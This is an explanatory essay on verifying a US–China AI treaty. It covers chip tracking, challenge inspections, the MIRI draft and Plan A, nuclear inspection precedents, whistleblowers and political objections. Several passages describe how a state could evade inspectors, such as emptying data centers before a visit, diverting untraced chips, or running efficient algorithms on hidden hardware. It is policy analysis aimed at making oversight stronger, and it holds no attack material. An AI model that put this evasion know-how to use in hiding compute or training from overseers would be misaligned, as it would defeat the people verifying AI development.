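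Rival powers have accepted this kind of monitoring before. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and checked what left it. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the treaty possible. However, a chip fits in a toolbox, so guards at a data center would need to search much more thoroughly than guards looking for missiles.

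Cameras and guards also can't show whether the chips are training a model. Inspectors would need the verification devices described earlier, and the treaty would have to give them the right to install and examine those devices.

### Visiting suspect sites

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site, declared or undeclared, that another member suspects. The member requesting the visit would normally present evidence, such as a thermal image of a supposed warehouse. Inspectors would then secure the exits, enter the building and look for chips or signs that someone has just removed them.

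Speed matters because the owner can use the warning time to hide the evidence. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that people have deceived inspectors during announced server inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which also provides for challenge inspections, allows about two days between the shortest permitted notice and the inspectors' arrival at the perimeter. To empty a site with 30,000 H100s in that time, the owner would have to remove 3,750 servers, or 78 an hour, and satellites might detect the trucks. The power and cooling equipment would probably still be there when the inspectors arrived. But two people with a van could clear a site with 16 H100s in an hour, so challenge inspections would be far less effective at small sites.

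States have been reluctant to use this right. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection. Accusing another government is a serious diplomatic step, and an accuser that is wrong loses credibility. States can also refuse an inspection. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, asked to visit two undeclared sites in North Korea. The government refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

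Baker and colleagues suggest treating a state's refusal to be inspected as a procedural violation and presuming that the state has something to hide. Other members could then respond without proof of a secret data center. For this to work, they would have to agree on the penalty in advance and be willing to impose it even on a country as powerful as China or the United States.

### Three proposals

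Researchers have worked out in some detail what an AI agreement could cover. Harack and colleagues published their analysis in July 2025, and four MIRI researchers published a draft treaty that November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents Plan A as a year-by-year scenario.

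| | Harack and colleagues | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | test which agreements states could verify | stop progress toward superintelligence | slow it down and keep it visible |
| Main limit | rules on data center computing in general | no training above 10^24 FLOP; approval needed above 10^22 | a ceiling on AI capabilities that rises over time |
| Sites covered | large and small data centers | every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | licensed data centers that hold nearly all AI chips |
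| Inspection | devices in data centers, plus a data center that both sides have verified | ongoing physical access; challenge inspections | each side audits the other's data centers and chip factories |
| Members | any group of states | US and China first, then as many as possible | US and China first, then others |
| Timetable | about five years of serious effort | in stages, with no fixed date | agreement in 2029; superintelligence delayed until 2040 |

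Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions: training across many sites loses little efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, and militaries use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to cover. Even so, they expect states to be able to verify rules on data center computing after five years of serious effort, though not today. Their assumption about training across many sites is more pessimistic than Rahman's estimates, in which very small sites waste a great deal of compute. States may therefore be able to leave more small data centers out of verification than the analysis implies.

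The MIRI draft has the strictest coverage, but it would not monitor a cluster of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Such a cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP, the level at which a run needs approval, in 18 days, so the draft would depend on honesty for many of the smaller runs it regulates. The cluster would need about five years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP, so leaving it unmonitored seems safe enough for enforcing that ban.

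Plan A would bring nearly all AI chips into licensed data centers, which its supporters call "whitesites". The dates in the table come from Plan A's website, and AI Futures Project adds that, in the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast of what governments will do.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. One of the plan's supplements, quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates with 80% confidence that China could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US clear evidence of a violation. That estimate assumes that the US enforces the plan competently and that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal.

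The untraced 1.5%, or about 300,000 H100-equivalents at today's total, could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than two and a half hours if it were all in one place. A lower limit therefore doesn't protect against a large hidden stock of chips. It helps mainly by making small declared clusters less useful to a cheater.

Plan A relies on hidden projects having too few chips to win. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with so few chips. That depends on algorithms improving slowly, so the plan would restrain algorithmic progress and let computing capacity grow, on the theory that ideas, unlike chips, leak to hidden projects. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter asked what would happen if both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm. Each could run it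 secretly on its hidden chips, and inspections of declared data centers would show nothing unusual. The researchers behind the plan acknowledge substantial uncertainty about covert projects and had different intuitions about them while writing it.

### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspection is the closest precedent with a long record. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), treaties commit all but ten states not to acquire nuclear weapons. The states bound by these treaties declare all their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, check the layout of facilities and install surveillance. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines how each of the International Atomic Energy Agency's tools might apply to AI.

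Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material and found that it was all there, but these inspections missed a large secret program to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered the program after the Gulf War. Much of it was at sites that Iraq had never declared, and some was in other buildings at Tuwaitha, the nuclear center that inspectors had been visiting for years.

A defector helped reveal Iraq's uranium enrichment program. In June 1991, inspectors followed up at a military base near Fallujah, where soldiers kept them out while trucks carried enrichment equipment away. The inspectors photographed the trucks, and the soldiers fired warning shots. These inspectors had much stronger powers than usual because the UN Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country. Inspectors under an AI treaty between the United States and China would not have comparable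 powers.

In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol to deal with these weaknesses. States that accept it must also declare related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs to look for traces of undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. The AI equivalent would be to declare chip factories, empty data centers and large orders of cooling equipment as well as working chips.

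Chips differ from nuclear material in ways that make inspection both easier and harder. A bomb takes a few kilograms of plutonium, while a large training run takes thousands of chips, a building to house them and a power supply. Advanced chips come from very few factories, and each can carry a unique identifier. They become outdated within several years, whereas plutonium stays usable for thousands of years.

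Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find on a swab years later, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as any other. The operator can copy the finished model to another country in minutes, so seizing the chips may come too late. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays much the same. Inspectors would have to examine far more legitimate activity than they do in the nuclear industry, because millions of AI chips do ordinary commercial work.

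### Informants and intelligence

Informants and spies have often pointed nuclear inspectors to undeclared sites. In August 2002, an Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz, and inspectors first visited it in February 2003. In 2009, the American, British and French governments exposed another plant, built into a mountain at Fordow, which their intelligence agencies had been watching. Iran had told the IAEA about it only days earlier.

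An AI treaty could give data center staff a protected way to report violations. Baker and colleagues favor private reports on a narrow set of matters, so that an employee could tell an inspector about a hidden cluster without publishing the company's code. Member countries would have to forbid retaliation and perhaps offer asylum. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and compare their answers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, but Baker and colleagues are less sure.

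The chance that someone reports a hidden site depends heavily on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If 500 people know and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is about 92%. That falls to about 22% if only 50 people know, or if 500 know but threats reduce each person's chance of reporting to 0.05%. The individual reporting rates are invented, and the calculation ignores how people who work together influence each other, but a state has good reason to keep a secret project small and its staff frightened.

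Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without anyone's permission, but it is hard to convince other countries without exposing a source. Governments that remember the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 may want more than an assurance. A challenge inspection can help, because the accuser names a place and inspectors whom other members trust go there to check.

### Objections

Many governments will not want foreign inspectors in their data centers, especially those that their armed forces use. Nuclear inspection is an imperfect precedent because the five official nuclear powers, including the United States and China, may keep their weapons and don't have to accept the inspections that other states do, whereas an AI treaty would have to apply most strictly to the two strongest countries. The missile treaty of 1987 is a better precedent, since each superpower inspected the other, though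 it covered a few types of weapon and not an industry on which both economies depend. Plan A tries to reduce the loss of sovereignty by leaving regulation to each country. Rodriguez and Cox summarize it as having no single global regulator but letting everyone verify what the others are doing.

Inspectors could also be spies. Harack and colleagues treat this tension between openness and security as the central political challenge for some agreements. It is easiest to manage when inspectors only count chips, because they don't need to see code or data and can use equipment the host has examined. States can also keep AI data centers away from secret military sites, so that visiting a data center reveals nothing about the military site. Checking what the chips compute is much more intrusive. The MIRI draft concedes that verification could leak sensitive information, and argues that an unrestricted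 race would be worse. Plan A would make AI research public anyway, which leaves less to steal but requires companies to give up their most valuable secrets.

Some critics of Plan A fear an "Orwellian dystopia". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the comparison. Its argument is reasonable for a plan that monitors large data centers, which almost nobody has at home. It is less convincing for a limit of 16 H100s, which would bring universities and medium-sized companies under inspection.

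Negotiations may also take too long. Six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the approval of the Additional Protocol, and in Plan A the agreement isn't reached until 2029. Baker and colleagues reply that a severe crisis can speed up cooperation even between rivals, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. Governments can also prepare before they agree on limits. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US use its AI dialogue with China to develop verification measures. In September 2026, fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

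Better inspection would leave a serious problem unsolved, because two governments can trust the inspectors completely and still disagree about who should be ahead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Even a signed agreement may not last. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

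Other countries may refuse to join. The MIRI draft estimates that under a US–China agreement without global enforcement, the next country would catch up in only a couple of years. The draft therefore proposes offering members security and access to AI, and using sanctions and export controls against holdouts. Plan A would also give other countries data centers on their territory and a share of the wealth that AI creates. Sanctions and export controls don't always work, as North Korea's nuclear weapons show. But a country outside an AI treaty would need many advanced chips, and it would have few places to buy them as long as the countries that make them are members.
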